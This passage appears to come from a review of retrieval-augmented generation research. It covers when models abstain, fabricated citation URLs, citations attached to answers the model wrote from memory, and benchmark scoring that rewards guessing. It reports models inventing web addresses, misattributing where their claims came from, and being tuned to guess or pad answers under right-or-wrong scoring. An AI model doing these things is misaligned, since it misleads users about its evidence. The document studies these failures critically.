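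The model stopped abstaining when it was given a single useful passage, even alongside nine irrelevant ones, so it could evidently detect whether the context contained an answer. It was much worse at handling contexts without one, where it withheld answers it could have given correctly and kept guessing at others.

The irrelevant passages lacked the answer but resembled the question in wording and meaning. Zhou and colleagues picked them with a search system, so they were much like the near misses that a real retriever returns. The result comes from an old 7-billion-parameter model answering Chinese questions, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

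### Facts missing from the collection

The broadest recent test also found that retrieval increased abstention, and the extra abstentions were correct. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built a collection from the Minecraft Wiki, a reference site for the video game, as it stood on 31 March 2025. They wrote 300 questions about features that the wiki documented only after that date and 700 about older ones. The models could use both the documents and what they had learned in training. Few of them should have known the newer features, and when tested without documents, they showed no sign of having learned the later pages.

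One question was how many armor points "copper horse armor" provides. The correct answer is four, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. With those pages in its context, Gemma 4 31B replied that they didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide zero points. Without documents, Llama 3.3 70B answered eight.

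When a model replies that an item doesn't exist, Thakur and colleagues call the reply a premise denial and don't count it as an abstention, because the model had no grounds for the claim. A legal retrieval system would make the same mistake by replying "There are only two" instead of "The search found two".

The table gives averages for 27 models. Thakur and colleagues ran 13 of them both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers.

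| Outcome | No documents | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Answerable: answered correctly | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One search significantly raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of the 40 combinations of model and thinking mode, and significantly lowered it in none. In 33 combinations, the models also attempted more of the answerable questions. The documents had therefore made the models better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, rather than just more cautious. The improvement remains if premise denials count as abstentions.

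When models could judge the retrieved text and request up to two more rounds of searching, correct abstention fell by ten points, undoing some of the earlier gain, and accuracy on answerable questions rose by less than one point. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after searching again it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. The drop in abstention agrees with Xie and colleagues' result for o4-mini. Thakur and colleagues can't tell whether the drop came from the extra text or from the prompt that asked models to assess it.

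*Rethinking Agentic RAG* argues that empty search results are a clearer sign that the answer is missing than loosely related passages are. This may apply here, since a search that always returns the nearest match will eventually return something only loosely related, such as the Magma Cube.

These results come from one game's wiki, which is unusually complete and consistent. Thakur and colleagues also didn't warn the models that the game might contain items newer than their knowledge. Such a warning might have reduced premise denials.

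### Why the experiments disagree

One possible explanation is that the models started with different abstention rates. A model that abstains on every question can only abstain less when given documents, while Qwen-2.5-7B started at 2.7%, so its rate could barely fall. In Xie and colleagues' test, Hermes3-3B had the highest abstention rate before search and the largest drop after it. In DeclineCraft, seven combinations abstained on at least 40% of unanswerable questions without documents. One search raised their abstention rate by an average of 18 points, compared with 44 points for the other 33 combinations.

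But the starting rate doesn't determine the direction of change. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest starting rate in DeclineCraft, 56.7%, and its rate still rose to 77.7%.

The reason a question has no answer is probably more important. The wording of the question about copper horse armor doesn't show that the answer is missing, so a list of the known kinds of horse armor gives the model a useful clue. The model doesn't need such a clue for the question about the 2030 World Cup, because it can recognize from the date alone that the match may not have happened yet. Documents can add little there, and passages about earlier tournaments might lead it to answer. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but it fits both the large gain in DeclineCraft and the small average loss in Xie and colleagues' test.

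The lawyer's request is closer to the Minecraft case because it looks answerable, and only a search of the decisions can suggest that there may be fewer than five.

The type of passage also matters, though related passages don't always reduce abstention. Several of DeclineCraft's results suggest that they can. Each question began with a short scenario about familiar parts of the game, which drew in passages on those parts. Removing the scenario raised correct abstention for all ten models tested. Adding query rewriting and a second ranking step, which should bring in closer matches, lowered correct abstention for all 12 models tested. But Zhou and colleagues' passages also resembled the question, and they made Qwen abstain more.

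Models may be less likely to abstain when a passage contains something that could pass for the answer. Setiawan's *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) compares cases where all five passages lack the answer with cases where Setiawan replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one. According to Mohammadi's description of the results in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), telling small models to abstain worked well when the answer was missing but not when a passage was misleading.

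That failure may be unavoidable if the model has no independent way to check the passage. A passage can be sufficient context under Joren and colleagues' definition even if the answer it contains is false. For the lawyer, a passage about a residential tenant and a broken lift would be more dangerous than one about lift maintenance, because the model could present the residential case as a commercial decision.

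Prompts differed between the studies too. In their main tests with documents, Joren and colleagues told models to use only the search results and to end with "The answer is:". The prompt didn't mention abstaining, and this omission may have encouraged guesses. But it can't explain changes between two conditions that used the same prompt, such as Mistral abstaining less often on Musique.

A model's size explains little about whether it abstains correctly. DeclineCraft shows no significant link between correct abstention and parameter count or release date, though larger models answered more questions correctly. In Xie and colleagues' test, two models of the same size, 3 billion parameters, lost 33.3 and 4.4 points. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how models use supplied documents, found that smaller open models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to abstain even when they had enough information.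 But it found that Claude models frequently did this too, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

Thinking modes had mixed effects on correct abstention. Without documents, thinking significantly reduced it in eight of the 13 models that Thakur and colleagues tested with and without thinking, often because the model denied the question's premise instead of saying "I don't know". With one search, thinking raised Qwen3 8B's correct abstention rate from 35.0% to 63.4% but lowered Gemma 4 31B's from 83.3% to 65.0%.

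### Requests that the documents partly cover

The lawyer wants five decisions, and the collection has only two suitable ones. Joren and colleagues would label that context insufficient, but a model that declined the whole request would leave out the two decisions it could have given. Mohammadi's small pilot study, dated November 2026, therefore scored each part of a question separately.

Mohammadi wrote five questions with three parts each. One asked whether a visa applicant had to pay a health surcharge, whether healthcare was then free, and whether the applicant's family was covered. Each question had six versions of the reference text that covered different parts, which gave 30 cases with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones. Some versions invited a false inference. One mentioned that applicants paid the surcharge and that their families had the same entitlement, but omitted what the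 payment bought, so a model might easily conclude that the whole family had free healthcare.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each case five times. At first, Mohammadi gave them the text without explaining how to use it. Claude made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts that the text did not cover, and Llama did so on 90%. They also added unsupported claims to about a quarter of the parts that the text did cover.

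Adding one sentence with instructions to answer only from the text and acknowledge any part of the question it didn't cover reduced the rates on uncovered parts to 0% and 6%. Llama also began to withhold answers to 7% of the covered parts. The models could evidently identify the gaps when instructed to, so the high initial rates mainly reflect their default behavior. Some of the original claims may have been correct, because Mohammadi counted anything absent from the text as unsupported even if it was true.

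After the instruction, most remaining errors were exaggerations. Where the text read "many job sites prohibit bots", a model answered "No" when asked whether automation was allowed. A model also turned a requirement for most degree programmes into a requirement for all of them. A legal answer might similarly turn a decision that a tenant could withhold part of the rent into a rule that tenants can withhold rent, and the error would be hard to see because the citation would be genuine.

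The judge models did not detect these exaggerations reliably. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged added claims in 2% of Claude's covered parts and 8% of Llama's after the instruction, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger judge, flagged them in 17% and 19%. Mohammadi's blind labels agreed with the first judge on 20 of 30 parts and with the second on 22. The pilot shows that the problem exists, but its percentages are rough because one person wrote all the questions and supplied all the human labels.

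The lawyer's request for five decisions is harder in one respect than Mohammadi's questions, which name three separate topics that a model can check against the text. The lawyer names only one topic and a number, so the model has to notice that the text contains only two decisions. Barali and Paudel's experiment, in which models padded lists to reach a requested length, is closer to this situation. Mohammadi also counted an answer as correct if it said nothing about a part the text didn't cover, whereas the lawyer needs the model to say explicitly that the search found no more decisions.

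### Commercial assistants

Outside researchers usually can't see all the text that a commercial assistant retrieves, so they can't tell whether it was enough to answer the question. They can still count how often the assistant responds that it can't answer. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University did this in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025). Its researchers gave excerpts from 200 news articles to eight chatbots with web search and asked them to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

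The chatbots answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signalled doubt in 15 responses and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot was the exception and declined more often than it answered. The articles were easy to find with a Google search, so the right answers were available on the web. The chatbots' searches may have missed them, or the models may have misread what they found, but the study can't show which.

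NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots with prompts about false claims in the news. In August 2024, ten leading chatbots gave no answer to 31% of the prompts and repeated the false claim for 18%. A year later, after web search had become common in chatbots, they answered every prompt and repeated the false claim for 35%. The share of prompts that got an answer avoiding or correcting the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%.

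NewsGuard attributes the change largely to web search, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of search because the models and the false claims also changed over the year. Some of the earlier non-responses were refusals to discuss sensitive political topics, which aren't abstentions for lack of evidence. Many of the prompts also concerned falsehoods that websites were spreading, so the chatbots may have retrieved pages that supported the false claim. Setiawan's small models failed to abstain in that situation even when instructed to.

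## How false citations arise in systems that search

Once a system has searched and decided to answer, it still has to attach sources to what it writes. It can do this in three ways:

1. The model writes a marker such as "[3]", and software replaces the marker with the title and address of the third document that the search returned.
2. The model writes out the title or web address itself, token by token, like the rest of the answer.
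3. The system finishes the answer first, then looks for a source to match each sentence.

### Copying, writing and matching

A system that uses markers, like OpenScholar, can cite only documents that its search returned. If the model writes "[12]" when there are only ten documents, software can reject the marker. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) notes that WebGPT, an earlier system that browsed the web, had similar protection because it collected references only from pages it had visited.

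The model can still choose the wrong number and cite a residential case for a sentence about offices. Copying a citation from a search result also ensures only that a record exists, not that the paper does. Google Scholar has entries for papers that nobody wrote, and a system that searched it could copy one of those entries without error.

A model that writes a source's web address itself can invent one even when the right documents are in its context. Web addresses follow patterns, such as a site's name followed by a year and a few words from a title. After reading a court's page for one decision, a model could change the year and the parties' names in the address and produce a link to a page that never existed. Rao and colleagues suspect that some research agents blend the addresses of retrieved pages in this way, but couldn't inspect the commercial systems to check.

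The third method has several versions. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that write an answer from memory and then search for evidence, and others that read documents first but run a separate search for citations afterwards. *SAFE* (2025) proposes matching each sentence to a source by similarity of meaning during generation. The cited source is sure to exist if software copies the match's identifier from an index that lists only real sources. If a model writes the reference itself, it can invent one even after the matching step.

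Late matching is also weak because the source played no part in producing the sentence. If the model invents a rule about lifts and rent, the search will return the closest passage it can find, even if no court stated the rule. But citing during generation isn't clearly better in practice. Rao and colleagues mention a comparison in which human evaluators found hallucination rates of 41% for citations made during generation and 37% for those added later.

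### Web addresses that lead nowhere

To measure how often commercial systems give false web addresses, Rao and colleagues collected addresses from two sets of answers. The first set came from a published benchmark of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. From it, they analyzed two deep research agents and eight models with ordinary search, all now more than a year old. The paper reports 53,090 addresses in total, but its counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269, so the larger figure probably includes systems that the analysis left out. The second set has 168,021 addresses from three models with search, which answered questions written by experts in 32 fields.

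Software requested every address and counted it as dead if the server didn't respond or returned any error except 403, a code websites often use to block automated visitors. It then looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine. If the archive had a copy from any date, the researchers called the link stale, and if it had none, they judged the address fabricated.

| System | Addresses | Dead | Stale | Judged fabricated |
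|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
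| GPT-4o-mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with search | 296 | 7.4% | 0% | 7.4% |

The two deep research agents had a combined fabrication rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. Google's agent supplied 73% of the agents' addresses, so the combined figure mostly reflects that one product. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight models with ordinary search, including all four from OpenAI, but Google's agent did much worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search. Searching in many steps therefore doesn't seem to cause fabrication by itself. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only addresses it has visited.

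The number of fabricated links in a report also depends on how many links the agent provides. Google's agent gave 113 per question, so a typical report contained about 15 that the test classified as fabricated. OpenAI's agent gave 41, including one or two classified as fabricated.

In the second set, 9.4% of addresses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 were dead, 8.5% from GPT-5.1 and 4.2% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reported fabrication range of 3% to 13% comes from the first set, because the main results for the second cover only dead links. The researchers also took the second set's addresses from the search tools' records instead of the models' text. The search engines may have returned some of those dead links, and a system that copies such a link correctly can still send the lawyer to a missing page without inventing anything.

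### Gaps in the archive

The archive test wrongly counts a real page that has disappeared as fabricated if the Wayback Machine never saved it. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this, yet they call their fabrication rates conservative lower bounds. That description is hard to reconcile with the gaps in the archive, which raise the rates.

They argue that their count is a lower bound mainly because it leaves out some addresses that might be fabricated, such as those that returned a 403 error. But when they opened a sample of those pages in a real browser, 99.7% were working or merely blocked, so the count can have missed few fabrications that way. The same check found that about half of the addresses with connection errors, which the main test had treated as dead, were also working or blocked. Other errors would make the count too low. For example, an invented address can appear to work if the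 website redirects unknown addresses to another page.

A rough correction shows how much the archive's gaps could matter. If the archive saved a share *c* of the real pages that later died, then:

true fabrication rate = judged rate − stale rate × (1 − *c*) / *c*

If *c* were 80%, the rate for OpenAI's agent would fall from 3.5% to about 1.9%, and the rate for Google's agent from 13.3% to 12.0%. Archive coverage of 65% would be enough to explain all the apparently fabricated addresses from OpenAI's agent, but coverage would have to be as low as 28% to explain all those from Google's. The evidence of invented addresses is therefore much stronger for Google's agent than for systems with rates near 3%.

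The four OpenAI models with ordinary search gave roughly 110 dead links in total, and none had an archived copy. A system that cites pages from a search index should occasionally cite one that has since gone offline but was archived. Rao and colleagues take the lack of archived copies as a sign that these models wrote addresses the search hadn't returned.

### Removing dead links

The same researchers built a program called urlhealth, which a model can use to test a web address before citing it. It labels each address as live, dead but archived, likely fabricated, or unknown. They gave it to three models along with 435 of the expert questions, and let the models check and replace links before finishing their answers. The share of confirmed dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

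These rates exclude addresses the program labelled unknown, which made up 10% to 20% of each model's links. In the browser check, 11% of a sample of unknown addresses were dead. If the same share applied here, the true rate of dead links would be about 1% to 3%, which is still a large improvement for GPT-5.1 and Gemini.

The tool helped GPT-5-nano, a weaker model, less. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were dead because it kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds.

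A working link proves only that something exists at that address. A model could pass the test by replacing a dead link with any live one, and Rao and colleagues didn't check whether the replacement pages supported the claims. They mention an earlier evaluation on the same benchmark that did check support and found a citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's agent and 94% for Claude with search, although both had low rates of fabricated addresses.

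Unsupported claims with real references were also common in HalluHard and may be common in everyday search. Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), a column by Lily Ray, describes a New York Times analysis of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. The summaries were accurate 91% of the time, but 56% of the accurate ones linked to sources that didn't fully support them, up from 37% with an earlier Gemini model.

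### Citations added to an answer from memory

A citation can support a sentence and still misrepresent where the sentence came from. For example, a model may state the rule from a famous court decision using what it learned in training, then cite a retrieved passage that mentions the same rule. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They consider a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the source also influenced what the model wrote.

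An unfaithful citation does little harm when the model's memory is right and the passage agrees with it. It is dangerous when a later court has changed the rule. The model may then state the old rule from memory and cite a passage about the new one, because the passage names the same case and uses many of the same words.

Wallat and colleagues tested how easily matching words attract a citation. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained for RAG:

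1. The model answered a question from five passages and cited them.
2. The researchers copied a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered passage in its context.

The added phrase was not evidence for the answer. Still, when the model repeated its earlier statement, it cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if the passage came from a random document, 57% if it came from a relevant document the model hadn't cited before, and 55% if it came from a document the model had cited for something else.

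Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared each altered context with the same context without the added words. In one example, the model said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited that summary instead. Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages.

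The comparison showed that citation counts can mislead when the model has already cited the passage for another sentence. When the researchers counted a citation to the altered passage anywhere in the answer, the rate was 79% to 90%. Without the added words it was 100%, because they had chosen passages that the model was already citing. Wallat and colleagues describe counting only citations for the copied statement, so this problem may not affect their 55%.

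Training a model to answer correctly didn't make it move its citations less often. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model, with rewards that didn't depend on which passage the agent cited. Two moved their citations about as often as the original model, and the third slightly more often. The experiment could have missed a change of less than about seven percentage points, and the agents had to use supplied passages instead of searching for their own.

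Neither experiment establishes that the answers came from memory. The article about Heath Ledger was still in the context, so the model may have taken the answer from it and then cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also admit that the model might have been following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage now contained some of the claim's words. The results are better evidence that superficial matches can determine which passage a model cites.

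### Changing the facts in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where a model's answer came from. They looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages. They then replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, and one that repeated the original had used its memory. For example, when the altered passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1977, the correct year, and cited three of those passages.

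Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that the researchers could classify came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate generally rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, with about 14 billion parameters. Size isn't the only factor, because Llama 3.1 8B is smaller than that model but had the highest rate of the six. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as claims from the passages.

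These rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 4.6% when they moved it by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. A model that ignores an absurd date is arguably behaving well, so the smaller changes give a fairer estimate. An early version of the experiment left the original dates in the passages' titles, where the models could still read them. Correcting this lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

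The percentages aren't comparable with those of Wallat and colleagues, who measured whether a citation moved to a passage with matching words. But research on one model's internal workings suggests how the two behaviors might be connected. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, *How Do LLMs Cite?* found that a model with 8 billion parameters chose citations by shallow rules of thumb, in a process that ran in parallel with the one producing the answer. If so, the model can attach a citation as easily to a fact from memory as to one from a document.

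Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify claims that a model had written from memory, using software that judges whether a passage supports a sentence. The software did no better than chance. They argue that this is unavoidable because a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with what it has written. That reasoning holds for ordinary documents, which usually agree with what a model remembers correctly.

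It doesn't explain the result of their own test, where the altered passages contradicted the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the model's number appeared in the cited passage for none of the 35 claims it made from memory and for 96.5% of the cited claims it took from the passages. A simple search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the software was evidently poor at spotting a changed date. Such software might also fail to warn a lawyer about a wrong year in a citation.

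Abbas and colleagues had more success by comparing the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the documents, but at most 45% of the claims this method flagged came from memory. The task is difficult partly because a model can know a fact and still take it from the passage. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original numbers without documents, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of them.

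Systems also make the opposite error and use a page without citing it. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They traced some claims to pages that the search had returned but the answer hadn't cited. Someone who checked only the listed sources might wrongly conclude that the model had invented those claims.

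### Real pages with false contents

A system can report a cited page accurately and still state a falsehood if the page is wrong. Ray, who works in search engine optimization, describes a case in her Search Engine Journal column. She asked Perplexity, an AI search service, for recent news, and it described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" to Google's search rankings. No such update had happened. Perplexity cited two real pages on marketing agencies' blogs that both described the update in detail. Ray identified the articles as machine-written.

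Those citations could pass all the checks described so far. The links worked, the pages supported the claims, and Perplexity may well have taken the claims from the pages.

Ray suspects that one machine-written article invented the update, other automated sites copied it, and the number of copies made it look reliable. She doesn't trace the copying from site to site, so this remains a theory. If she is right, asking a system to find a second source would do little to catch the error, because the second source could be a copy of the first.

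Her own experiment suggests that copies aren't necessary. In January 2026, she published an invented article about another Google update, claiming that Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews repeated the story, including the pizza detail, although her site was the only source. A BBC journalist then tried something similar on a site with little traffic, naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Google's Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT all repeated the claim, but Claude did not.

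Google told the BBC that its results can be poorer for "data voids", subjects on which the web has little information. The journalist had chosen a question that almost nobody would ask, so his test doesn't show how often false pages affect ordinary searches. The test is more relevant to the lawyer, since few pages discuss broken lifts and commercial rent. If a machine-written law blog described an invented decision on exactly that point, a search would probably rank the blog above genuine decisions about other repairs.

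Comparing a claim with an authoritative record can help. When ChatGPT repeated Ray's invented update, it added that the announcement didn't match Google's formal communications. A legal research system could look up each decision in the issuing court's records and leave out any it found only on a blog.

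## Deciding when to answer: accuracy against coverage

After a search, a system has to decide whether to show its answer or abstain. A more cautious system gives fewer wrong answers but also withholds some right ones. How cautious it should be depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### The coverage curve

A system can give every draft answer a confidence score and show only the answers that score above a threshold. The threshold determines coverage (the share of questions answered) and selective accuracy (the share of those answers that are right). Lowering it raises coverage. If the scores are informative, the added answers are less likely to be right than those already shown, so selective accuracy tends to fall. Plotting selective accuracy against coverage for every threshold produces a curve.

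For a given set of draft answers, the curve ends at the same point whatever the confidence score, because at full coverage the system shows every answer. If 68 of 100 drafts are right, selective accuracy at full coverage is 68%. A confidence score unrelated to correctness gives a roughly flat line at 68%. A perfect score would rank all the right answers first, so selective accuracy would stay at 100% until coverage passed 68%. Better retrieval can raise accuracy at full coverage, but a better confidence score raises it only at lower coverage.

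To see how many correct answers are lost by abstaining, suppose a system is asked 100 questions and has sufficient context for 60 of them. It answers 90% of those 60 correctly, and 35% of the other 40. It could answer every question, or abstain whenever the context is insufficient. It could also use a confidence score to choose which of the 40 to answer. Suppose it chooses ten this way and gets eight right.

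| Policy | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 68 | 32 | 100% | 68% |
| Answer only with sufficient context | 54 | 6 | 60% | 90% |
| Also answer the ten confident cases | 62 | 8 | 70% | 89% |

Abstaining on all 40 gives up 14 right answers to avoid 26 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is more than 14/26, or about 0.54, of the benefit from a right one. A lawyer who might put an invented decision in a court filing would accept that trade, but a student who wants leads and checks each one might not.

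### The penalty rule

Kalai and colleagues discuss a scoring rule that turns this cost into a confidence threshold. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is:

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than k/(1 + k). To make a chosen threshold *t* the break-even point, the tester sets the penalty to:

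k = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% therefore needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% needs 9. For 75%, the formula gives 3, but the paper prints 2, which is the penalty for about 67%. The 0.54 above comes from the same formula (0.35/0.65). The table applies the rule to the three policies.

| Threshold | Penalty | Answer everything | Sufficient context only | With ten confident cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
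| 0% | 0 | 68 | 54 | 62 |
| 50% | 1 | 36 | 48 | 54 |
| 75% | 3 | −28 | 36 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | −220 | 0 | −10 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, answering every question gives the highest score. At a penalty of 9, answering the ten confident cases lowers the score because only 80% of those answers are correct. Answering the 60 questions with sufficient context adds nothing to the score, because their 90% accuracy is just enough to break even.

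### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most tests use the scoring rule in the first row of that table, which gives zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention. Under this rule, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, allows partial credit, but its rubric may still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing hallucinations. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of four older tests, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. It adds that the scoring can influence a model directly when developers also train on the benchmark, because a model that withholds its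 answer to a GSM8K problem, for example, receives no reward.

Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search fails to settle a question, a RAG system still scores better by guessing if the test marks answers only as right or wrong. A developer who tuned a legal search tool on such a test would have a reason to make it fill all five places on the lawyer's list.

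Counting only right answers can also hide large differences between models. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each accurately described 38.8% of entities. But Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of them and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on under 3%.

### Benchmarks that penalize errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer without search or documents, and are told that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Abstentions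 and partly correct answers count as zero.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which has an unusual denominator:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026) reports a rate of 86% for GPT-5.5 and warns that this doesn't mean most of its answers were wrong. The model answered 57% of questions correctly, and it was wrong on 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37% of the total. The table combines those rates with scores from Artificial Analysis to estimate how each model's answers divided. The last row uses a later copy of the leaderboard, and its hallucination rate follows from the model's accuracy and score.

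| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |

GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than Opus 4.7 but scored lower because it gave wrong answers instead of abstaining far more often. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, scores higher than both, mainly because it answers more questions correctly. When it doesn't give the right answer, it is about twice as likely as Opus 4.7 to give a wrong one rather than abstain. A rising score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that models are getting better at abstaining.

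Scores have still risen quickly. In November 2025, the best of 36 models scored 4.8, and only three scored above zero. By autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first, with 44. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports a score of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon on a revised version of the test, which may not be comparable. A high score can come from answering more questions correctly as well as from abstaining when unsure, so the score alone doesn't support the headline's claim that Carbon is the least likely to hallucinate. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the earlier leaderboard, 1%, presumably because it abstained on nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly.

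Kalai and colleagues wanted penalties in the main tests that developers compete on, because they thought a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence. The main tests have started to change in this way. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in the company's main index, which no longer includes any of the four older tests. Another of the company's indexes, for models that make decisions about documents, includes a multiple-choice test with an option to decline.

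### Penalties for products with retrieval

AA-Omniscience tests parametric memory, but Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, applied penalties to three commercial RAG products. They collected one web document for each of 1,000 SimpleQA Verified questions, gave every product the same collection, and asked each question three times. Eighteen of the documents turned out not to contain the answer. They kept those questions and counted any answer to them as an error, even a true one, because the product must have used something other than the collection.

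In the table, the figures in brackets recalculate each score with those true answers counted as right.

| Product | Right | Abstained | Penalty 1 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.925 (0.929) | 0.862 (0.872) | 0.757 (0.777) |
| Google | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.916 (0.938) | 0.793 (0.848) | 0.588 (0.698) |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.840 (0.844) | 0.767 (0.777) | 0.645 (0.665) |

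Google's product drops from second place to last as the penalty rises, according to do Rosario and colleagues. The bracketed figures suggest that this drop depends on how they treat true answers. Without that treatment, Google's product leads at a penalty of 1 and stays ahead of CustomGPT.ai's at every penalty shown.

Whether the stricter treatment is fair depends on the customer. A law firm may want answers only from its own files, where a model's memory is unlikely to help. Google's product attempted the 18 unsupported questions in 53 of 54 trials and was right in 33 of those, or 62%. At that rate, answering raises the score if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 but lowers it if the penalty is 4, which requires 80% accuracy to break even. The success rate would presumably be much lower on private files, though the experiment didn't test any.

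All three products were right on 97% to 98% of the questions they answered, so they had little to gain by abstaining more. Per 100 questions, CustomGPT.ai's product gave about ten fewer right answers than Google's but reduced wrong answers by less than one. That would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did roughly 14 times as much harm as a right answer did good.

Nearly nine in ten of CustomGPT.ai's abstentions were on questions whose answers were in the collection. In most of those cases, its search had returned no citations. Abstaining after an empty search protects users when the collection lacks the answer, but it also withholds answers whenever the search misses a document that contains them.

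The authors work for CustomGPT.ai, but their product didn't come first, and they published their logs. They also disclose that they told the OpenAI and Google products, but not CustomGPT.ai's, to decline when the collection lacked an answer. The 18 unsupported questions are enough to separate Google's product from the other two, but not to separate CustomGPT.ai's from OpenAI's.

### Objections to a fixed penalty

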